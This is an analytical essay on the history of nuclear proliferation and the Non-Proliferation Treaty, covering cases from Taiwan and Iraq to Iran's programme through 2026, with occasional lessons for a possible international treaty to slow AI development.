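The usual explanation for Taiwan's restraint, that the United States had good spies and a dependent ally, is mostly right, but the Americans did not rely only on spies. Albright and Stricker found that Chang was not an American source in the 1970s, so the CIA probably had others inside the programme then. But the Americans also learned a great deal from a German diplomat, from embassies that heard about reprocessing deals and from IAEA inspectors. An earlier study by Albright and Corey Gay, summarised in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997), credits the IAEA with a vital role in uncovering the secret work of the 1970s. Taiwan was buying its most important equipment abroad then, which gave outsiders more chances to notice. An insider was more valuable in the 1980s, when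 much of the work was computer simulation and research that looked civilian.

Knowing about the Taiwanese and South Korean programmes would probably have achieved little if the United States had had no leverage over the two governments. In the early 1960s the United States watched China prepare to build a bomb and considered attacking its nuclear sites, but President Johnson decided that force was too risky and that an embargo would not work. Burr similarly argues that the United States lacked the power to redirect nuclear work in India and Pakistan.

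American leverage alone would have restrained Taiwan somewhat more than knowledge of its programme alone. Taiwan needed American support throughout, and its fear of losing that support helps explain why it never tried to test a bomb or build a stockpile. But Chiang broke his promise of 1976 despite the threat, because he could reasonably hope that the Americans would not find out. If there had been no inspectors or informants, Taiwan would probably have moved more slowly and hidden its work better, and it might well have finished the reprocessing plant.

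The American government also has to want to use its leverage. It had some leverage over Israel, which wanted American jets, but President Nixon chose not to use it. Taiwan was different because Nixon wanted better relations with China, and a Taiwanese bomb could have ruined them. Burr thinks this was the main reason Nixon's administration and the next one pressed Taiwan so hard.

The United States had to stop Taiwan's programme twice because the 1977 agreement left Taiwan with a reactor, spent fuel and trained staff. Albright and Stricker write that the agreement was also ambiguous enough for Taiwan to interpret some of its limits in its own favour. In 1988 the Americans closed the reactor permanently and removed the nuclear material, so starting again would have taken years.

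Albright and Stricker conclude that a country can be made to give up a nuclear programme without first solving the security problem that led to it. Taiwan's case supports this, since China was still a threat when the programme ended in 1988 and the American defence treaty had lapsed. But they acknowledge that few countries are as vulnerable to pressure as Taiwan was. American leverage over Taiwan has also weakened since then. Hunter, in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, cites an estimate that Taiwan now produces 64 per cent of its military purchases at home.

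Members of a treaty to slow AI could use this kind of leverage against smaller countries that depend on foreign chips, but not so easily against the United States or China, neither of which relies on the other for protection. Even with smaller countries, refusing to sell chips would take longer to work than refusing to sell reactor fuel, because a power station soon needs more fuel, while a government that already has enough chips can keep training models for years.

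Some people in Taiwan think the United States treated the island unfairly. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) complains that Washington stripped Taiwan of strategic capabilities in the 1980s while American policies helped China become a superpower. Alexander Huang, a strategist at Tamkang University, calls Chang a traitor and thinks nuclear weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Albright believes they would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have reduced American support for Taiwan. His view is more persuasive for the period when Taiwan was building the bomb, because China would have had a strong reason to attack before the bomb was ready.

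## What happened when members of the treaty cheated?

Taiwan and South Korea gave in to the United States because they depended on it for protection. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran had no such protection to lose. All five belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and secretly tried to acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. North Korea was the only one to succeed.

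| | Joined | What it hid | How outsiders found it | How far it got | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Enrichment plants and work on a bomb design | Inspectors searched the country after the 1991 war | A little enriched uranium, none of it fit for a bomb | Defeat in war, then years of inspection |
| North Korea | 1985 | Plutonium, and later enrichment | Inspectors' samples in 1992; American intelligence in 2002 | A nuclear test in 2006, after it had left the treaty | Nothing has; a deal froze its plutonium work from 1994 to 2002 |
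| Libya | 1975 | Centrifuges and a bomb design bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan | Informants in Khan's network and a seized cargo in 2003 | Crates of parts and no enriched uranium | A deal with Britain and the United States in 2003 |
| Syria | 1969 | A reactor suited to making plutonium | Israeli intelligence | A nearly finished reactor, with no known reprocessing plant | An Israeli air strike in 2007 |
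| Iran | 1970 | Enrichment plants and research on weapons | An exile group in 2002; Western intelligence in 2009 | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025 | Unresolved after two rounds of bombing |

### What Iraq hid

Iraq bought a large research reactor called Osirak from France in the 1970s and installed it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The reactor would have run under IAEA safeguards with French technicians on site, but Israel did not trust these arrangements. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started up.

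Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, which is easier to conceal than running a reactor. Its scientists tried several methods and put most of their effort into machines called calutrons. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned them, because they needed huge amounts of electricity and labour. Few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive such a wasteful method, and export controls left out much of the equipment. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, with help from German engineers, and on the design of an implosion bomb.

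All this time, IAEA inspectors were visiting Tuwaitha to check the fuel for Iraq's smaller research reactors, and they found it where Iraq said it was. They had no practical way of getting into the nearby buildings where Iraqi scientists were developing the calutrons. Their reports were therefore accurate about the fuel but no help in judging whether Iraq wanted a bomb.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from fuel that was under inspection and build a single bomb within months. The war interrupted the work, and Iraqi officials admitted to the plan only in 1995. The plan qualifies Baker's finding that no state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq never carried out the diversion, but it had decided to, and inspectors who came every few months might have discovered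 it too late.

The air campaign of early 1991 missed several of the most important sites because the attackers did not know what those sites were. The ceasefire terms then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 guards kept a team of inspectors out of a military base near Fallujah and fired into the air as the team photographed lorries driving off with calutron parts. Iraq admitted to the uranium enrichment programme the following month. In September inspectors seized documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

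Inspectors removed Iraq's remaining bomb-usable fuel and destroyed the programme's plants. The programme never recovered, although the American and British governments wrongly claimed in 2002 that Iraq had revived it. Inspection worked well here, but Iraq accepted it only because it had lost a war.

### How Iraq changed the rules

Robichaud points out in Asterisk that Iraq was one of several embarrassments for the IAEA, which also discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency concluded that it could no longer just count what governments declared, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol.

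States that accept the protocol agree to give inspectors some of the powers that were imposed on Iraq, such as visits at short notice. They must also declare more of their activities, from uranium mining to centrifuge manufacture, whether or not any nuclear material is present. A secret enrichment plant needs ore, machines and trained staff, so a fuller declaration gives inspectors more chances to notice inconsistencies.

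These powers would have made the buildings at Tuwaitha much harder to hide. They help less when a government refuses to let inspectors in, and a government that plans to cheat can refuse to accept the protocol. The Stimson Center notes that Iran signed it but never ratified it, and applied it only provisionally. The centre thinks there should be no new nuclear deal with Iran unless it accepts the protocol as binding law.

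### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off accepting inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors tested this by swabbing the equipment. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. The North Korean samples gave several dates, so the declaration was false.

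The IAEA asked to see two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

In 1994 the American government considered bombing the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul, the South Korean capital. It negotiated instead, and in an agreement that October, North Korea froze both facilities under IAEA monitoring, while the United States promised fuel oil and two civilian reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, during which North Korea also halted work on two larger reactors that could have produced many bombs' worth of plutonium a year.

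The deal left the spent fuel in the country and did not stop North Korea from trying another route to a bomb. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly working on enrichment, then cut off the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, claiming it owed only the one day's notice left over from 1993. It separated plutonium from the stored fuel and tested a bomb in October 2006. It has since built what the Stimson Center calls a rapidly expanding arsenal.

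Inspectors doing routine work under the old rules caught North Korea early, but it still built a nuclear weapon. Other governments had about 14 years to act between North Korea's false declaration and its first nuclear test. They had no threat that North Korea believed and no offer that both sides would honour.

### Has any member built a bomb?

As far as anybody can confirm, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the treaty, but North Korea's case makes this less reassuring than it sounds.

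American intelligence agencies judged in the 1990s that North Korea might already have made one or two bombs from its undeclared plutonium. If it had, it built them while it was a member of the NPT. The agencies inferred this from the amount of plutonium that was missing, and there is no proof. NPT members have also never formally agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. If it was not, North Korea was still a member when it tested its bomb.

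North Korea did most of the slow work of building a bomb while it was still a member of the NPT. It ran the reactor, built the reprocessing plant and accumulated the fuel, and left only when it was ready to use them. If a treaty to slow AI copied the NPT's exit clause, a member could assemble a large stock of chips under inspection, give three months' notice and then begin a forbidden training run.

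### The Khan network and Libya

Khan learned about centrifuges in the early 1970s while working for a Dutch company that served a European enrichment firm. He took designs home to Pakistan and became a leading figure in its bomb programme. He built a network of foreign engineers, manufacturers and middlemen to get parts that Pakistan could not make. In the late 1980s the same people began selling to other countries.

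Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts, and North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s. Khan's associates also approached Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and the Gulf War ended the discussion. Libya placed the largest order, for an almost complete enrichment plant and the plans for a bomb. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and the network shipped them through Dubai with paperwork that disguised their destination. Customs officers in any one country saw only what looked like an ordinary order for precision metalwork.

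British and American intelligence agencies broke the network by recruiting people inside it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly, and it is still unclear how much the Pakistani army knew.

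Robichaud thinks export controls and the other barriers to proliferation held up surprisingly well even against Khan. That is fair as a judgement about the number of new nuclear states, but too generous about the spread of centrifuges, because Khan's designs saved Iran years of work and helped North Korea gain a second source of bomb material.

Libya, a member of the treaty since 1975, got the least for its money. It lacked the engineers to use what it bought, and many of the parts were still in their crates when inspectors arrived. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, months before the seizure of the ship. That December he agreed to give up the programme in return for an end to sanctions and better relations. The seizure probably helped persuade him by showing how much the two governments knew.

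American and British teams soon took the key equipment out of Libya. Eight years later, rebels supported by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed Gaddafi. Keeping crates of centrifuge parts would not have saved him, but the Stimson Center argues that his fall taught other governments that giving up a nuclear programme does not guarantee long-term security. North Korean officials have publicly drawn the same lesson.

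### Syria's hidden reactor

Syria built its reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. The design resembled that of North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. The builders put a plain outer shell around the reactor, ran the cooling pipes underground and did without the fences and air defences that would normally attract attention.

Israel found Syria's reactor before the IAEA did, so the Stimson Center's description of it as undetected until its destruction in 2007 is true only of the IAEA. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs from inside the building. The United States confirmed what they showed but preferred diplomacy, and Israel attacked on its own that September, before the reactor had begun operating. Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new building on the site, but inspectors who visited in 2008 still found particles of uranium that Syria had never declared.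 The IAEA later concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

### Iran from 2002 to 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Construction alone did not clearly break the rules, because Iran's arrangement with the IAEA at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors later found older, less visible breaches, including uranium imports and enrichment experiments that Iran had never reported.

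Iran halted its organised weapons programme in 2003, according to the Stimson Center, but continued to conceal some of its nuclear work. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the council ordered it to stop certain activities. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts the series of sanctions that followed when Iran did not comply. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered. The plant was too small to be much use for fuelling power stations but large enough to enrich uranium for a bomb.

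An agreement in 2015 limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, capped its stockpile and gave inspectors wider access. In return, the UN lifted its sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, for which it had no convincing civilian use, and cooperated less with inspectors.

Robichaud believes that a careful, patient cheater is likely to succeed, and that Iran might already have the bomb if it had not started work on weapons too early. Events after 2018 support his view. Iran did most of its enrichment at declared plants, where inspectors could measure each step towards bomb-grade uranium but had no power to stop it.

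On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain despite years of investigation, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

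### What inspectors can still see

The United States joined the Israeli campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's working enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The attackers also targeted other parts of the nuclear industry, including a centrifuge factory at Karaj and the unfinished reactor at Arak, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* reports that 18 buildings at Isfahan appear to have been heavily damaged, and that American strikes there seem to have targeted the entrances to tunnels where Iran may have stored enriched uranium.

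Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then partly restored it. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to a statement to the board by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). They had not entered the bombed sites. In February 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, offered to reopen the bombed sites and dilute the uranium enriched to 60 per cent in exchange for full relief from sanctions, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. A second round of talks, in Geneva on 17 February, ended with both sides agreeing to draft deals. On 28 February Israel and the United States attacked again, and all inspections stopped.

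Since then, inspectors have returned only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Before June 2025 they had inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat on the missing Isfahan plant. They have lost what the IAEA (2026) calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors say where material is without weighing it all again. To restore it, Iran would have to account for everything that happened during the gap, so a visit alone will not be enough.

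The most important missing material is the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the IAEA estimates Iran had just before the first attack. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. At the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per weapon, that is enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, and most of the enrichment work is already done. The agency also cannot locate about 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels.

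The IAEA's Grossi believes that slightly more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium is in the tunnels at Isfahan. In The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026), he says satellites have recorded no movement suggesting that Iran has removed it. He thinks some is still at Natanz and that the attacks may have destroyed some elsewhere. The IAEA also tracked a convoy that removed what was probably a substantial amount from Fordow shortly before the 2025 war. According to Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*, American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can reach the Isfahan uranium through a small opening, but are confident they would notice if Iran tried to move it. These are all informed guesses, because nobody from outside Iran has checked the material since June 2025.

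Nobody has inspected the new enrichment plant either. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the plant works and is next to the uranium, Iran might be able to enrich the uranium to weapons grade without moving it where a satellite could see it. That makes American confidence about detecting movement less reassuring.

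In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against. In November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

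In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, blamed the attackers, arguing that the agency lost track of the uranium because of the bombing. He also argued that the agency's members condemned Israel's strike on Iraq in 1981 but have said nothing this time. The war did disrupt a working inspection system, but that does not fully explain why Iran has refused access since then. Najafi has also said that safe access to the bombed sites is physically impossible, yet in February 2026 Eslami was offering that access if Iran got something in return.

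### Does force delay a programme or hide it?

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the usual example both for and against using force. Israel's supporters say the attack kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein, since Iraq never replaced the reactor. Critics answer that Iraq's largest and most secret effort came afterwards, and that Israel had destroyed a facility that inspectors could visit. Saddam might have tried enrichment anyway, so the later effort can't be blamed entirely on the attack. The attack probably did close the plutonium route, but it also gave him a reason to spend more and hide the work better. Ten years later, Iraq was closer to a bomb than before the attack, and other governments knew less about its work.

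Syria is the best example in favour of using force. It is not known to have tried again after Israel attacked its reactor, partly because it had relied on North Korea for the reactor and could not easily replace it. Civil war broke out four years later. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than a decade, which let the Syrian government pretend it had lost nothing important and had no need to retaliate.

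Estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme have varied widely. A preliminary American intelligence report put the delay at less than six months, which the White House called "flat-out wrong", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Institute for Science and International Security also thinks the visible destruction is inconsistent with so short a delay, and it found no sign that enrichment had resumed, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. In October 2026 Grossi told the board there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Six months therefore looks too low for the plants that outsiders know about. Iran may be holding back because it expects any rebuilt plant to be bombed. That would still count as a delay, but it would last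 only as long as the threat.

Some evidence suggests that Iran hid nuclear work after the 2025 strikes. Analysts quoted by The Jerusalem Post found that the 2026 strikes did little new damage to enrichment plants and concentrated on sites linked to building a weapon. One was Min Zadai, a partly underground complex that they suspect was central to Iran's attempts to recover after the first war. If they are right, the 2025 strikes had pushed Iran towards the bomb within nine months. But the claim comes largely from the Israeli army, which needed to justify an attack, and the IAEA has said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

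The threat of force alone can drive a nuclear programme underground. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports Eslami's claim that Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. He has an interest in saying so, and secrecy about Fordow also helped Iran avoid inspectors. Still, a government that fears air strikes has good reason to build underground, and governments that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects should expect rivals to hide their data centres too.

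The strikes may also have changed what Iran wants. Grossi says it "cannot be excluded" that some factions in the government now think the country needs a nuclear weapon to be safe. So far, the attacks appear to have stopped enrichment at the known plants for well over a year. But as a result, the inspectors who used to measure Iran's most dangerous uranium no longer know for certain where it is.

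## How many states sought the bomb, and what held the number down?

Programmes that caused a crisis, like those of Iran and Iraq, are easy to remember, but several others ended quietly. Political scientists have tried to list every programme. A full list would let researchers work out how often attempts succeeded and test the usual explanations for why so few countries have nuclear weapons.

### Counting the attempts

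Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver: today's nine nuclear states and South Africa. The world has roughly 190 countries, so only about one in six ever explored a programme, and nearly half of those never launched one.

The success rate is about a third if exploring nuclear weapons counts as an attempt, and well over half if only programmes count. The number of programmes is also slightly uncertain. Bleek's original summary gives 17, and a version that appeared eleven days later gives 16.

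*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) lists 21 countries with programmes and nine with weapons. Its data end in 2002, before North Korea's first test. It dates a programme from the year a country's top leader authorised it or, if the record is unclear, from the year the country's nuclear activity increased noticeably. This rule includes Argentina, whose military government secretly began building an enrichment plant in 1978, but excludes Egypt, which never obtained the large reactor it needed to make plutonium. The list also leaves out Libya, which was secretly buying centrifuges at the time.

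In a survey that Jo and Gartzke cite, Ariel Levite counted eight more countries that had tried and given up, among them Canada, Italy and Switzerland, and two that were still trying, Algeria and Libya. He also counted Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as former nuclear states, because they inherited weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which extends Bleek's data to 2023, excludes these three because they never had operational control of the weapons.

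| What counts as an attempt | Countries that tried | Countries that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a programme (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Launching a programme (Bleek) | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Having a programme by 2002 (Jo and Gartzke) | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Jo and Gartzke's list, with North Korea's later success | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Jo and Gartzke's list, with North Korea's success and Levite's ten extra attempts | 31 | 10 | 32% |
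| All of these, with the three former Soviet republics | 34 | 13 | 38% |

The dates are less reliable than the totals. Jo and Gartzke date the end of Taiwan's programme to 1976, although secret work continued there into the 1980s, and the end of Iraq's to 2002, about a decade after inspectors destroyed its plants. Both countries had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so dating the end of Taiwan's programme too early overstates the treaty's effect, and dating Iraq's too late understates it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that with so few cases, small changes in coding can reverse a study's findings.

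Treaty members that sought the bomb also succeeded less often than outsiders. Of the seven countries that Baker lists as pursuing nuclear weapons while they were members, only North Korea got them, and it announced its withdrawal first. Asterisk names six countries with nuclear ambitions that refused to join in the early years: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. The last four built the bomb. But both groups are small, and Israel had assembled its first devices before the treaty existed.

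### What forecasters expected

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He did not say this was the most likely outcome, so comparing his highest figure with today's nine nuclear-armed countries somewhat exaggerates the treaty's success.

Carl Robichaud's history in Asterisk traces the warning to a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Four countries already had them, so the total would have been 12. It was six, because only China and Israel had built the bomb by then. India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never did. McNamara also thought many more countries could follow as costs fell, but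 his list did not include Pakistan or North Korea.

Most forecasters at the time thought that technology was the main obstacle. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. This was true of the three countries that had them at the time, but it was a poor guide to what others would do. The gap between the forecasts and the outcome is therefore a bad measure of what the treaty achieved. Governments' later efforts explain part of the gap, but another part exists because forecasters wrongly assumed that countries able to build the bomb would want one.

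### India's test and the suppliers' response

According to Jo and Gartzke, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, authorised work on a nuclear explosive in late 1964, soon after China's first test. His successor, Indira Gandhi, cancelled the project in 1966. A group of scientists continued without permission, and she approved a new project in 1972. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The country did not have weapon components ready for quick assembly until 1988.

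The test alarmed other governments because it showed how civilian imports could lead to a bomb. The CIA had expected only one more country to cross the nuclear threshold between 1966 and 1976. A year after the test, it listed ten candidates.

The NPT did not ban the sale of enrichment or reprocessing plants, so the main exporters agreed on rules of their own. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would export only under IAEA safeguards. A group of suppliers known as the London Club also began to meet. It became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and in 1978 adopted voluntary guidelines, which the Soviet Union also accepted.

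France had already agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and West Germany was selling an enrichment plant to Brazil. Forecasters expected about 46 countries to be reprocessing plutonium by 1990. Joseph Nye, who worked on non-proliferation in President Carter's State Department, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2024 that Carter's efforts ended both deals. Nye was defending a policy he had helped to run, and his account is too generous about Brazil, whose armed forces ran secret nuclear projects outside IAEA inspection from the late 1970s to the late 1980s.

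Pakistan built the bomb despite the suppliers' controls. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a group of scientists in 1972 that he intended to develop nuclear weapons. Losing the French plant made plutonium much harder to get, but Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuge designs gave Pakistan another route. The sale of the plant was conspicuous and one government could cancel it, whereas Khan bought centrifuge parts in many small orders from several countries. Jo and Gartzke count Pakistan as a nuclear state from 1987, when Khan strongly hinted that it could make a weapon. Pakistan tested several weapons in 1998.

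The United States also eased its pressure on Pakistan at a crucial time. It had cut off aid over the nuclear programme, but resumed the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army.

### Does the treaty restrain its members?

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, two political scientists, found 13 statistical studies of whether the NPT was associated with less proliferation. Six concluded that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

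These studies are hard to interpret because countries choose whether to join the treaty. A country that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining and gets help with civilian nuclear technology. If most members are like this, few would start weapons programmes even if the treaty had no effect. Several countries joined only after deciding against the bomb. Sweden ended its programme in 1969 and ratified the treaty in January 1970, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining.

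Other members may have wanted nuclear weapons but joined under pressure, or joined under one government and regretted it under a later one. Iran ratified the treaty under the Shah, and the revolutionary government that replaced him was still subject to inspections. The treaty could restrain countries like these, but outsiders cannot easily identify them, because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide that.

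Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to get round this problem by matching treaty members with non-members that, given their circumstances, seemed about as likely to have ratified. They treated each country in each year as a separate case. Among the matched cases, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but says the question may be impossible to settle statistically. The treaty probably restrains some members, but the nearly sixfold gap probably overstates its effect, because governments that secretly want the bomb have more reason not to join.

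The treaty could plausibly have this effect in two ways, even if inspectors miss some secret plants. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains that members learn more about each other's behaviour and intentions, which makes cheating riskier. Optimists also think that domestic politics helps keep governments to their commitments.

### Sanctions that nobody sees

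Sanctions have a poor record against countries that already have weapons programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out the countries that sanctions deterred. In the late 1970s, American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, which gave governments that depended on American trade or protection a strong reason not to start a programme. Those that started anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions against them rarely worked.

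Nicholas Miller studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American sanctions, and found that sanctions helped to deter new programmes after the late 1970s but did not halt existing ones. According to his Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

Jo and Gartzke's dates broadly agree. In their list, nine countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980. In the 1980s Romania and North Korea started programmes, and Yugoslavia and Iran restarted old ones. None of the four was an American ally at the time. Argentina and Brazil fit the theory less well, because they began in 1976 and 1978, just as American policy was hardening, and continued until 1990.

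Taiwan seems to contradict the claim that sanctions cannot halt a running programme. Miller allows for such cases in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), arguing that a credible threat can stop a programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. This fits Taiwan in 1977, but less obviously in 1988, when its leaders had already seen how the United States would react.

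Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, largely accepted his case. He explains convincingly why few recent proliferators have been American allies, but it is hard to say how much of the decline came from sanctions alone. Countries that depended on the United States often also had its protection, which gave them less need for a bomb, and the suppliers were tightening their rules in the same years.

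Sanctions to enforce an AI treaty might similarly appear to fail, because the public would see the countries that defied them but not those that decided not to try.

### Protection and superpower collusion

Both superpowers discouraged their allies from building nuclear weapons. After India's test, the United States renewed its promises to defend non-nuclear allies in Europe and Asia, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact, its alliance in eastern Europe. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 after receiving American guarantees.

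McNamara wrongly expected four countries to build the bomb. Three of them, Australia, Japan and West Germany, were American allies, which suggests that American protection mattered. But Sweden gave up too, though it belonged to neither Cold War alliance, and France built a bomb despite belonging to NATO. A guarantee also has to be believable, since South Korea started its programme because it doubted the American one.

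Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the non-proliferation regime rests on collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. In their account, the superpowers were rivals but shared an interest in stopping weaker countries from getting a weapon that would make those countries harder to control.

The history supports much of this. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the NPT in earnest in 1965, in what Robichaud calls a "tacit partnership". They also worked together against South Africa's planned test in 1977 while competing almost everywhere else. But collusion was weaker when a superpower's friends were involved. The United States, for example, tolerated Israel's bomb and resumed aid to Pakistan.

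The partnership did much less to restrain the superpowers themselves. At the end of the Cold War they still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

### What export controls can hold back

The evidence on civilian nuclear trade is mixed. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. If this is right, tighter controls on civilian exports should reduce proliferation.

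Miller disagrees that civilian nuclear power is a large part of the problem. His *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The two studies measure different things, since a country can receive nuclear assistance without building a power station. Power stations might even encourage restraint, as when Taiwan's dependence on American fuel gave the United States leverage over it.

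Centrifuges are a serious problem for export controls. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear engineer, argued in 2014 that many countries could develop simple centrifuges with their own engineers. If so, restricting exports would not stop a determined government, and only governments that did not want the bomb would go without it. Libya is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since it bought designs and parts from Khan and still could not enrich uranium. But countries with better engineers would have an easier time, and a simple centrifuge does not have to match a commercial one to produce enough material for a bomb.

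Denying countries the technology cannot explain most of the restraint so far. According to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020), 31 countries had enrichment or reprocessing facilities at some time between 1939 and 2012. Some of these were small laboratories, but far more countries began the hardest part of the work than ever built a bomb.

### Norms and lack of demand

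Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons did more to hold the number down than guarantees, controls or threats. The norm grew partly out of horror at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1967 Latin American countries also created a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. Regional promises like this reassure neighbours who might otherwise build a bomb out of fear of each other.

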